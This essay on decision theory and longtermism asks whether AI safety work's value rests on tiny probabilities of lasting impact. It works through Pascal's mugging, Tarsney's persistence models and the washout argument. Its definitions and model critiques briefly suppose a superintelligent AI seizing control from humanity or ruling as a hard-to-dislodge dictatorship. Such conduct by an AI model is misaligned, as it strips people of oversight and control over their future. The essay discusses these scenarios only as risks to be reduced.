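# Whether the long-term value of AI risk work depends on tiny probabilities of lasting impact

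## Where small probabilities enter the case for AI risk work

Work to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) has two main branches. Technical researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and policy specialists try to get companies and governments to develop powerful systems with care. Some people support this work for the sake of those alive today, but much of the philosophical case for it concerns people who do not exist yet. An AI catastrophe could end human history or permanently spoil it, so avoiding one would also benefit everyone who might live afterwards.

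In models of efforts to improve the far future, most of the value often comes from a small chance that the effects last for thousands or millions of years. Some critics conclude that AI risk work is the kind of bet on remote possibilities that sensible people decline. Some defenders answer that the risk from AI is far from remote, or that AI outcomes may become permanent, in which case we should expect very long-lasting effects. The two sides often have different probabilities in mind.

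### The basic concepts

The usual tool for comparing uncertain actions is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a study by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares charitable causes, gives an example. One option saves 10 people with 99% certainty. Another has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected values are 9.9 and 12 lives, so someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble. A person might well accept that gamble but balk at a one in a hundred billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people, which also has an expected value of 12 lives.

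Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, use a weaker definition, on which influencing the long-term future for the better is one key moral priority among others. The stronger version matters here because it ranks causes mainly by their effects on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend it largely by pointing to how many people may live in the future. Humanity would have more than 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species, and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years. Their main estimate is 10^24 future lives in expectation. They also run the argument with 10^18 and 10^14, because they share the worry that the larger figure depends on tiny credences in speculative scenarios such as space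 settlement.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential value. This definition is based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013), which describes the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the lasting destruction of its potential. An existential catastrophe can happen without extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a case in which a superintelligent AI takes control from humanity and creates a nearly worthless future, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas.

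Fanaticism, in the technical sense, is the view that for any sure good, some tiny probability of a vastly greater good is better. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on the value of an outcome must accept it. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, shows how badly this can go. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and claims he can use magical powers to reward him. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger has such powers and will use them as promised is one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100, and he can find no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet. The mugger does not need to promise an infinite reward. However low Pascal sets the probability, some finite reward is large enough to outweigh it, so long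 as the probability does not fall as fast as the promised reward grows.

The story is easy to dismiss because it involves magic, so Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, rewrote it. The new mugger wants a drink in a pub and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action affects humanity's survival. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, sees a similarity to some serious arguments for reducing existential risk. Bostrom has estimated that an interstellar civilisation could support at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. With that many lives at stake, Tarsney observes, changing the probability of such a civilisation by around 10^-30 would seem to justify passing up enormous amounts of good.

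### Four factors in the value of one grant

Suppose that a donor gives $1 million to a group working on AI safety. The long-term value of the grant depends on four things:

- the baseline risk, meaning the chance of an AI catastrophe if the donor gives nothing;
- the marginal contribution, meaning the amount by which the grant changes that chance;
- the chance that the difference between catastrophe and no catastrophe lasts for a very long time;
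- the chance that the future, if it does last, is very large and good.

The numbers below are illustrative. The baseline risk of 10% is the top of the range that Greaves and MacAskill gave in 2021 for expert judgement. The marginal contribution lowers this risk by one in ten million, from 10% to 9.99999%. The table lists this reduction as one millionth of the baseline risk so that the rows can be multiplied together. The last two values are not based on data.

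| Factor | Illustrative value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk of AI catastrophe | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Share of that risk which $1 million removes | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that the difference lasts | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Chance that the lasting future is very large and good | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 billion |

The baseline risk would alarm anyone, yet multiplying it by the other factors thus gives a probability of only one in a hundred billion, the same as in the 1.2-trillion-life gamble. Expected value still favours the grant by a wide margin. If the large future holds 10^18 lives, the grant adds ten million lives in expectation. The same money would save 250 people through antimalarial bednets, at Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of about $4,000 per life. The grant has the higher expected value if the large future holds more than 25 trillion lives,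 and the most cautious of their three estimates of the future's size is 100 trillion.

The marginal contribution is the least certain number in the top half of the table. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, got the figure of one in ten million by scaling down to $1 million an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could cut extinction risk from all sources by one percentage point. Tarsney also made a deliberately unfavourable calculation, in which $1 million buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next thousand years. If all that work could shift the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, $1 million would shift it by 2 in 100 trillion. The two results differ by a factor of five million, and Tarsney warns against taking any such figure too seriously.

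For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assumed a risk of only 0.1% over the coming century and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert 1% of it. The billion would then reduce the risk by one in 100,000, and each million by one in 100 million if the effect scales evenly with the money. They concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates of this kind. When they made this assumption, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it. They call the field's neglect crucial to their argument, and another million dollars usually achieves less as a field grows.

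A project's marginal contribution is its chance of preventing a catastrophe minus its chance of causing one, for example by speeding up a dangerous technology. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, one commenter wrote that many people in AI safety believe some respected projects raise the risk, and disagree only about which ones. If a grant has three chances in ten million of averting catastrophe and two in ten million of causing it, the net reduction in risk is one in ten million, the figure in the table. If the two chances are swapped, the grant does harm in expectation, and a larger future increases the expected harm.

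*Beyond Existential Risk* sets out the same structure as a formula. Let P be the probability that no existential catastrophe happens, and K the expected value of the future if none does. Write x for making the grant and b for the baseline in which the money goes to waste. The gain in expected value is then

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The expression P_x − P_b combines the baseline risk with the marginal contribution. K_b covers how long the future lasts and how good it is. (The second term covers grants that improve the future without preventing a catastrophe, such as work on better political institutions.) One unlikely scenario can dominate the result because K_b is an average over possible futures whose sizes differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, so the largest ones outweigh the rest. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a credence of 0.01% in humanity filling the Milky Way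 adds at least 10^32 lives to the expected total, so how one divides one's credence among smaller futures hardly matters.

### Why a high risk of catastrophe does not settle the matter

People who hear AI safety compared to Pascal's mugging often reply that the probability of an AI catastrophe, known informally as "p(doom)", is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, explains what is wrong with this reply. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. When you object that this is a mugging, he answers that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%. His answer fails because you doubt that he can affect the coin, and the odds of the coin have no bearing on that.

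The same point applies to the table. If the baseline risk were 50% instead of 10%, and the grant removed the same share of it, the final product would rise from one in 100 billion to one in 20 billion, which is five times higher but still minuscule.

Tarsney adds that catastrophe and survival both have substantial probabilities, and an AI safety grant shifts a tiny amount of probability from one to the other, much as a single vote does in a close election. The grant is not a slim hope of rescue from otherwise certain doom. Tarsney considers this description more accurate because we should care about how things turn out, not whether we were the cause. But he also expects that anyone who dislikes a tiny chance of a vast prize will equally dislike paying for a tiny shift between two middling chances.

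Thornley does not think that AI safety is a mugging. He thinks an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is too high for that, since most of his readers are within about four steps of acquaintance of presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is a reason to expect some influence, but he gives no number for it, and access to powerful people is a long way from changing what happens. The comparison with Bostrom's mugger supports his view better. A chance of one in ten million is a billion times higher than the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion, and even the full product in the table is 100,000 times higher. People disagree about whether such odds are low enough to ignore, and about whether to judge a single grant or the combined effort of everyone in the field.

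The possible permanence of AI outcomes affects a different row of the table. If the difference were certain to last, the product would rise a hundredfold, to one in a billion, and the value of AI risk work would no longer depend on an effect lasting against the odds. But $1 million would still remove the same small share of the risk, so the donor would still be buying a small change in probability.

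### Two kinds of duration

Two lengths of time are easy to confuse. The duration of the risk reduction is how long an action keeps the yearly chance of catastrophe lower than it would otherwise be. The persistence of the difference is how long the world stays different because an action changed an outcome, such as survival.

A reduction in risk that lasts only a year might make a difference that never ends. For example, a safeguard might detect dangerous behaviour in one generation of AI systems for a year and be useless against the next generation. If humanity would have gone extinct in that year without it, everyone born in later centuries owes their existence to it. It is also possible for a long-lasting reduction in risk to make only brief differences. Laboratories might follow a safety rule for two centuries and avoid a series of accidents, each of which society would have repaired within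 a few months. Avoiding any one of those accidents would make a difference only until the repairs would have been finished.

Greaves and MacAskill rely on this distinction when they estimate the value of preparing for pandemics. They assume that $250 billion of spending lowers extinction risk by a proportional 1% for the next 100 years, and not at all after that. Each $100 still adds 200 million future lives on their main estimate of the size of the future, 200 on the low estimate and 0.02 on the most cautious one. These figures differ because the estimates differ in how many people will live after this century if humanity survives it, while the protection lasts 100 years in every case.

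They explain the long reach of such actions with the idea of a persistent state, a condition of the world that, once entered, can be expected to last for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. For an action to make a lasting difference, however, the alternative must also last. Suppose that a safeguard prevents extinction this year, but humanity then faces a 1% chance of extinction in every later year. Humanity can expect to survive for about a century, and the benefit of the safeguard ends when a later disaster causes extinction anyway. Researchers call such a disaster a nullifying event because it no longer matters afterward whether the earlier action succeeded.

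An AI catastrophe need not leave the world empty. Greaves and MacAskill describe futures in which an AI system, or a dictator with AI police and soldiers, rules a civilisation as populous as any that free people would have built. Such a future then differs from a free one in how good the civilisation is, and the difference lasts only if the bad regime stays bad and the good one stays good. Both depend on lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that it is very unlikely to be reversed for a very long time.

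### The two questions

The disagreement about AI risk work therefore comes down to two questions. One is whether its long-term value depends on a small chance that its effects last a very long time, or whether AI outcomes are durable enough that lasting effects are likely. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney found that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. His models cover efforts to make a lasting difference in general, with existential risk as the working example, so they don't settle whether AI is an exception.

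If one sets that small chance aside, it is unclear how AI risk work ranks against global health and animal welfare. The think tank Rethink Priorities concluded from a series of studies that it is hard to show that existential risk work clearly beats all the alternatives without relying on very unlikely outcomes of great value. In its study of risk aversion, existential risk projects were far more cost-effective than the next-best options when their effects lasted 10,000 to 100,000 years, but only about as cost-effective as campaigns to free hens from cages when the effects lasted 100 to 1,000 years.

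## Models in which an action's influence fades over time

The effects of most actions fade over time. A later government may repeal a reform, or a rival may make the same discovery a few years later. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney asks how quickly effects can fade before a donor who counts all future people equally would do more good by helping people now. He answers with two models, one in which humanity stays on Earth and one in which it spreads to other stars.

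### The $1 million comparison

A foundation can spend $1 million on either public health in poor countries or research on pandemic risks from new pathogens, an example of work that reduces existential risk. When Tarsney wrote, the charity evaluator GiveWell's lowest estimate of the cost to save a life was about $3,000, for vitamin A supplements. At that cost, $1 million would save about 333 lives. Tarsney counts each life as 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health, so the benchmark is 10,000 QALYs. For most of the uncertain numbers, Tarsney chose values unfavorable to the pandemic research.

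The research aims at a target state in which the part of the universe we could reach contains an intelligent civilisation. Tarsney counts only the good the research does from 1,000 years from now, the year 3022, onward. The chance of the target state in that year is roughly the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and p is the amount by which the grant raises it.

From then on, a nullifying event can erase the difference the grant made. A negative one, such as a self-destructive war, ends the civilisation that the grant helped to save. A positive one creates a civilisation where there would have been none, for example because another intelligent species evolves on Earth or settlers arrive from elsewhere in the universe. After either kind of event, the world is the same whether or not the foundation made the grant, so the grant stops adding value.

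Together the two kinds of event occur at a rate of r per year. The chance that none has occurred after t years is e^(−rt), and the average wait for the first one is 1/r years. At r = 0.01, the average wait is a century, and the difference has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a millennium.

### If humanity stays on Earth

In the steady-state model, civilisation produces the same value every year until it ends. The expected value of the grant is

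EV = p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = T.

Here v is the value of civilisation on Earth, which Tarsney sets at 6 billion QALYs a year. T is 500 million years, an early estimate of when the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable. The integral is the expected number of years that the difference lasts, which is almost exactly 1/r unless r is so small that the time limit T matters.

The grant matches the benchmark when p × v × (expected years) = 10,000. Tarsney's main value for p is 2×10⁻¹⁴, or 2 in 100 trillion. At that value, the grant adds an expected 0.00012 QALYs for each year the difference lasts, so the difference must last 83 million years in expectation. This requires r to be no higher than about 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, because the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may exceed that threshold on its own, without counting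 wars or plagues.

The value of p matters a great deal, and the available figures come from very different sources. Tarsney's figure comes from the unfavourable calculation based on working hours, which treats every hour of work over the next thousand years as equally effective. Tarsney thinks this figure is far too low, because the first efforts on a neglected problem should achieve more than the average effort, and work done 500 years from now cannot prevent a catastrophe that happens before then.

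For biotechnology, Tarsney uses a 2017 estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that $250 billion of biosecurity spending would remove at least 1% of the extinction risk. Their estimates of that risk over a century ranged from 1.6 in a million to 2 in 100, which gives values of p from 6.4×10⁻¹⁴ to 8×10⁻¹⁰. Todd's estimate for extinction risk from all sources gives 10⁻⁷. Tarsney also includes a value of 10⁻¹⁰ that is not based on a study, only to show how the results change under a less severe assumption. None of these figures is specific to AI. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about AI spending gives 10⁻⁸.

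| p for a $1 million grant | Basis | QALYs per year of persistence | Years needed to match 10,000 QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻¹⁴ | Tarsney's low estimate from working hours | 0.00012 | 83 million |
| 6.4×10⁻¹⁴ | Biosecurity, lowest estimate of the risk | 0.00038 | 26 million |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Tarsney's illustration | 0.6 | 17,000 |
| 8×10⁻¹⁰ | Biosecurity, highest estimate of the risk | 4.8 | 2,100 |
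| 10⁻⁸ | Greaves and MacAskill's assumption for AI | 60 | 170 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Todd's estimate for all extinction risk | 600 | 17 |

The required persistence falls from longer than the time since the dinosaurs died out to less than a generation. Whether the grant needs very long-lasting effects therefore depends on tractability, or how much a given sum of money can change the chance of catastrophe. If nullifying events occur once a century, the grant still beats vitamin A supplements when p = 10⁻⁷, but loses by a factor of more than 800,000 when p = 2×10⁻¹⁴. The required persistence is also shorter if the future is more valuable. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system eventually supports a hundred times as much value as today, the difference needs to last only about 170 years.

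### If humanity settles other stars

The cubic growth model adds a term for space:

EV = p × ∫ [v + w × n(s × t)] × e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to T.

Here w is the value each settled star produces in a year, s is the speed of settlement, and n(x) is the number of stars within x light years of Earth. The full version also allows for a delay before settlement begins, which Tarsney sets to zero. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the distance, hence the model's name. Tarsney assumes settlement at a tenth of the speed of light, 300 million people per star living happy lives, and an end date of 100 trillion years, when the last stars burn out.

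With p still at 2×10⁻¹⁴, the grant now beats the benchmark if r is below about 0.000135 a year. That is one nullifying event every 7,400 years, compared with one every 83 million years in the steady-state model. Most published estimates of current existential risk that Tarsney cites imply at least one chance in 10,000 a year, so the threshold is near the bottom of their range. Tarsney considers long-run rates above the threshold possible but high.

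| Nullifying events per year | QALYs from the grant, Earth only | QALYs from the grant, with space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 120 | 470 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 11,900 | 4.5×10¹⁵ |

On Earth, a tenfold fall in r makes the grant roughly ten times as valuable, until the time limit starts to matter. With space settlement, the same fall can make the grant 10,000 times as valuable, because while settlers are still spreading through the Milky Way, the integral is proportional to that of t³ × e^(−rt), which equals 6/r⁴.

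The cubic term also shifts value toward later years. In the steady-state model with a known r, half the value arrives while the difference is still more likely than not to exist. With cubic growth, later years are so much more valuable that they contribute more to the total, even though the difference will probably not last that long. At the threshold rate, half the grant's value comes after about 27,000 years, and the difference has only a 1 in 40 chance of lasting until then. So even when r is known exactly, much of the value depends on a small chance of long persistence.

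### How small credences come to dominate

Nobody knows r, and Tarsney argues that it is a mistake to pick one value. The results should be averaged over the possible values, and the favourable ones can dominate the average. For example, the grant with p = 10⁻¹⁰ needs to persist for 17,000 years on Earth to break even. If a donor is 99% confident that nullifying events strike once a century and gives 1% credence to once in a million years, the expected persistence is about 10,100 years, and 99% of it comes from the million-year scenario. If the donor raises the credence in that scenario to 1.7%, the grant breaks even.

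Such averaging makes the effective rate fall over time even if the true rate is constant, because the longer a civilisation has gone without a nullifying event, the more likely it is that such events are rare. In the very long run, the effective rate depends mostly on the lowest rate that one takes seriously.

If p is 2×10⁻¹⁴, the grant would be worth 60,000 QALYs, six times the benchmark, in a civilisation that was certain to last until the Earth became uninhabitable. A donor would therefore need at least a one-in-six credence in near-perfect stability for the grant to meet the benchmark. At p = 10⁻¹⁰, the required credence drops to about one in 30,000. Credences in the billionths or trillionths could determine whether the grant meets the benchmark only if the future is enormous as well as long.

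Space settlement makes it so. Instead of guessing a full probability distribution for each quantity, Tarsney proposes minimum credences that anyone not overconfident should have:

- at least one in 1,000 that humanity will settle other stars, if it survives the next thousand years;
- given settlement, at least one in 1,000 that nullifying events happen no more than once in a million years;
- given settlement, at least one in 100 that it proceeds at 80% of the speed of light or faster;
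- given settlement, at least one in a million that the average star supports 10²⁵ happy lives at a time, as simulated minds on computers that draw on most of the star's energy.

The rest of the credence goes to unfavourable assumptions. The first two items have a joint probability of one in a million and make the grant worth 474,000 QALYs, 47 times the benchmark. Adding the vast populations lowers the joint probability to one in a trillion but makes the grant about 160 billion times as good as the benchmark. Higher speeds hardly change this result. The chance that this scenario holds and the grant makes the difference is 2 in 10²⁶, so a donor who acts on the calculation is relying on a far smaller probability than the one in the trillion-life gamble.

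Tarsney admits that the minimum credences are judgements. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the chance of the vast simulated populations might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considers that overconfident, because the scenario requires only technologies that appear feasible and motives we can understand. But no data could show whether one in a million is a fair minimum, and the result is proportional to that minimum.

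### How much probability one would have to ignore

Tarsney suggests a way to measure how much a choice depends on remote possibilities. For each option, he removes the worst and best outcomes, up to some probability µ at each end, and recalculates the expected value. The smallest µ that changes the decision is called µ*. The score is 1 − 2µ*, so it is closer to 1 when a smaller cut is enough to change the decision.

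One gamble in Rethink Priorities' study offers a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,200 lives. The safer option ranks higher if one ignores about 0.18% of the probability at each end of the range of outcomes. Another gamble offers a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion lives, and ignoring less than two trillionths of the probability at each end is enough to make the safer option rank higher.

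For the choice between existential risk work and public health, Tarsney gives two rough cases. In the pessimistic one, the advantage of the long-term grant might depend on a conjunction of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. In the optimistic one, p is 10⁻⁷, and space settlement, high speeds, vast populations and very rare nullifying events are each more likely than not. One might then have to ignore 10⁻⁸ or more before public health won. Tarsney warns against taking either number literally and leaves open whether such a score should affect our decisions at all. (A decision theory that Tarsney proposed in 2020 sets limits on when one may ignore small probabilities. By its standards, cases like this one are borderline.)

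These figures apply if a payoff is the difference the grant makes. The answer can change if a payoff is the total value of the outcome. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving, the grant raises this chance by one in ten million, and all futures in which humanity survives are equally large. Cutting the best and worst 1% from both options then preserves the grant's advantage, because survival and extinction are both far more likely than 1%. When payoffs are totals, a choice depends on remote possibilities if most of the future's value lies in a few improbable and gigantic scenarios, as it does under the minimum credences above, and not merely because p is tiny. Tarsney's view in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, that we should care about how things turn out and not whether we were the cause, favours counting totals.

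### Whether the models assume too much

In a 2022 critique, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry point out that the rate r applies only from the year 3022, so an action's effect must first survive a thousand years. They expect people who strongly doubt that effects persist to reject this assumption, because forecasts of political and economic events seem to lose their accuracy within about a decade.

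The problem is worst for the larger values of p, which come from estimates of near-term risk. Suppose that a grant lowers the chance of extinction in the next few years by 10⁻⁷, and that humanity then faces a 1% risk of extinction every year. Humanity's chance of surviving from then until 3022 is about one in 23,000. The p that belongs in Tarsney's model is therefore only about 4×10⁻¹², and the persistence needed after 3022 rises from 17 years to almost 400,000. But the same grant would add about 60,000 QALYs in expectation, six times the benchmark, and the model omits nearly all of them because they come before 3022. If benefits are counted from today and p means the change in near-term risk, the break-even durations in the first table stay the same and the thousand-year gap disappears.

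Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity and partly because the assumption is unfavorable to longtermism. On the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level, which would make the grant more valuable. Tarsney replies that most of today's gravest risks were unimaginable a century ago, so new ones may replace those we overcome. Spreading to other stars would protect people from asteroids but might do little against engineered pathogens or hostile AI. These are reasons to doubt that the risk will fall, but they don't show that it will stay level, and a rate that rises with technology would be worse for the grant than anything in the model.

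Friedman and colleagues add that influence can fade without any nullifying event. They imagine someone who teaches a generation of leaders to avoid nuclear war, but whose lessons are forgotten by the leaders' successors. The risk reduction then ends sooner, which lowers p. But if the leaders did prevent an extinction before they retired, the difference between survival and extinction remains after the lessons are forgotten.

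The working example doesn't fit AI risk well. Its target state is the existence of an intelligent civilisation, so a hostile AI that wiped out humanity and built its own civilisation would count as a success. Applying the model to AI requires redefining the target as something like a civilisation that serves good ends. A revolt that freed people from an AI dictatorship would then be a positive nullifying event. Friedman and colleagues expect such events to be very rare, because a superintelligent AI with bad goals would be hard to dislodge. They also think a well-designed superintelligent AI would make extinction less likely. If they are right, r is lower for AI than for pandemics. But they argue only briefly, from what such systems could do, so the stability of AI outcomes needs separate evidence.

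The model allows for harm because p, a difference between two probabilities, can be negative. In a discussion of Thornley's *Paper summary* (2022), one commenter objected that the model leaves out accidental harm. Work on existential risk might draw attention to dangerous information, give decision makers a false sense of security or intensify competition between AI laboratories. Thornley replied that the argument requires only that some way of spending $1 million raises the chance of survival by at least 2×10⁻¹⁴, all things considered.

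This is correct in the model, but a donor still has to find such a grant. Uncertainty about whether a grant helps or harms also means that its effect must last longer to break even. Suppose a project will shift the risk by one in ten million, with a 60% chance of reducing it and a 40% chance of increasing it. The net p is 2×10⁻⁸, and the break-even duration rises from 17 years to 83. If the odds are 50.1% to 49.9%, it rises to about 8,300 years. A project with a large influence that could be good or bad may therefore need its effect to last as long as a project with a tiny but reliable influence does.

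Tarsney's calculation with minimum credences includes a small chance of stars full of happy simulated minds, and it assumes that the other possibilities for settled space are not negative on average. Friedman and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, since settlers might take factory farming with them or run vast numbers of miserable simulations. They don't think including such futures would reverse Tarsney's conclusion, and they note that their possibility would strengthen the case for work that prevents them. It would also weaken the case for work that only keeps humanity alive.

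In the same discussion, the philosopher Michael Plant raised the more basic objection that Tarsney's models beg the question. They assume an action that changes the whole course of the future and estimate how long the change lasts, but the sceptic doubts that we can knowingly do such a thing. Thornley answered that a persistent difference only has to last long enough, not forever, for the long-term option to beat the benchmark in expectation.

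That corrects Plant's description of the claim but gives no reason to believe that p is above zero. Tarsney concedes this, describing the argument for the value of p as minimal and the treatment of tractability as simplified. Some lasting differences are easy to make, such as burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, where it will probably still be in a million years, but it is hard to make one that matters. For extinction, part of the problem is simple, because humanity cannot be alive in 3022 if it dies out this decade. Anyone who can lower the risk this decade can therefore affect the far future without forecasting anything about it. Whether a given project lowers the risk is an empirical question, and the models take the answer as an input.

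### The washout argument

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that we cannot be justified in believing that any action now available will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. His three arguments concern infinite effects, ignorance and small chances.

The infinite version supposes that the universe might never end and that every action might therefore have infinitely many good and bad effects. Adding these up gives infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, and even a 0.1% credence in such a universe makes the overall expected value undefined. Tarsney avoids the problem by stopping the calculation when the last stars burn out. Schwitzgebel considers such a cut-off reasonable but also a concession, because if ignorance justifies ignoring everything after that date,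 it might also justify an earlier cut-off. The argument doesn't threaten AI risk work in particular, since giving people vitamin A supplements would also have infinitely many effects.

Schwitzgebel's argument from small chances resembles Tarsney's model. For a donation to matter in a billion years, an unbroken chain of events must connect it to that time. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking in each century, the chance that it lasts is less than one in 10^1,000,000. Schwitzgebel then tries more generous numbers, with a 1% chance that existential risk nearly vanishes and good values become permanent within 10,000 years, followed by a 1% chance of failure in every million years. If that first 1% chance comes true, the chain has a 0.004% chance of lasting the next billion years, so the overall chance is the product of the two.

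These generous numbers are less damaging than they look. At a 1% chance of failure per million years (r = 10⁻⁸), Tarsney's low-end grant is worth slightly more than the benchmark if humanity stays on Earth, and 4.5×10¹⁵ QALYs if it settles space. Even with a 1% credence in the space scenario, the grant would be billions of times as good as the benchmark. About 99% of this value would arrive within the first billion years. Tarsney also suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

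Schwitzgebel's preferred estimate is much more pessimistic. He suggests that a lasting influence might require a thousand separate pieces of luck, each with odds of one in ten, which makes the expected value practically zero. This estimate has the weakness that Tarsney identified in single estimates of r. If someone gives one chance in a million to the view that twelve such pieces of luck would be enough, the overall chance of success is at least one in 10¹⁸, however unlikely success is on other views. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), by Richard Yetter Chappell, quotes and rejects an earlier version of the argument, which held that humanity cannot survive a million years of existential risk at 1% per century. That is true if the risk stays at 1%, but a 1% credence in a risk of one in a million per century is enough to put the chance of surviving that long at about 1%. Averaging in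 this way keeps the expected value from being practically zero, but makes it depend on the unlikely scenario.

The argument from ignorance is harder to answer with averages, because it concerns whether an action helps or harms. Schwitzgebel illustrates it with a deliberately outrageous case for nuclear war. In his example, existential risk is 2% per century, and a war would have a 5% chance of destroying humanity but would frighten any survivors into lowering the risk to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving those 10,000 years is 13.3% without the war and 14.0% with it. Schwitzgebel doesn't believe the conclusion. He uses it to show that anyone can invent such stories and attach numbers to them, and that we have no good way to tell which are right at a distance of a billion years. A longtermist could reply that preventing extinction is surely slightly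 more likely to be good than bad, and that this is enough when the stakes are so high. Schwitzgebel denies that we are justified in believing it is even slightly more likely to be good.

Thorstad takes a more moderate view in *The scope of longtermism*, arguing that the best option overall may also be the best for the long-term future less often than many longtermists suppose, because the choices people actually face often have features that limit the importance of long-run effects. His argument allows for exceptions, and existential risk is the obvious candidate.

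Schwitzgebel himself supports work on AI risk for the sake of our grandchildren and, much more conjecturally, of people living 600 years from now. He thinks we should stop giving weight to effects at some point between a thousand and a billion years from now, but doesn't say when. If the limit were 10,000 years from now, a grant with p = 10⁻¹⁰ could add at most 6,000 QALYs on Earth and would do less good than vitamin A supplements. A grant with p = 10⁻⁸, the value Greaves and MacAskill assumed for AI, would do more good than the supplements if its effects lasted 170 years.

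## Models that compare a temporary with a permanent fall in risk

Tarsney takes the change in humanity's chance of survival as an input and models how long the difference lasts. The philosopher Toby Ord and Tom Adamczewski built a model that starts instead from the risk in each century, so it can compare lowering the risk for one century with lowering it permanently. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) extended the model and reached the unexpected conclusion that the higher we think the risk of extinction is, the harder it is to argue that reducing it has astronomical value. *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad's later version of the paper, adds faster kinds of growth.

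### One century or every century

Suppose that each century humanity survives has a value of v and carries the same chance r of extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

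Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and then stops working. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The value of the action is therefore

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

The gain does not depend on the level of risk. If r is 20% and f is 10%, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If r is 2%, the chance rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even an action that removed all of this century's risk would be worth no more than v.

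If the action cuts the risk by the same fraction in every century, the gain is

v/((1 − f)r) − v/r = (v/r) × f/(1 − f).

With r at 20% and f at 10%, a permanent cut is worth about 0.56v. That is less than six times the value of a temporary cut, because a species that faces an 18% risk every century still won't last long. A permanent 90% cut from the same starting risk would be worth 45v. Permanence matters much more when the risk is already low. At 0.1% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth 111v, more than a thousand times as much as a temporary one.

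### Why a higher risk can make a cut less valuable

The pessimist's case for reducing risk is even weaker if we compare cuts of the same number of percentage points, which may be fairer because halving a 20% risk is arguably harder than halving a 2% risk. A cut of one percentage point this century is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%. Both cuts add the same chance of survival, but survival is worth less to a species that will probably die out soon anyway.

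Growth doesn't remove the problem, because it raises the value of the temporary 10% cut far more for an optimist, who thinks the risk is low, than for a pessimist. If the century i centuries from now is worth i² times as much as this one, the cut is worth 4.5v at a risk of 20% and about 50,000v at a risk of 0.2%. If value instead grows in proportion to i³, as in a steady expansion through space, the cut is worth about 60v at the higher risk and 75 million v at the lower.

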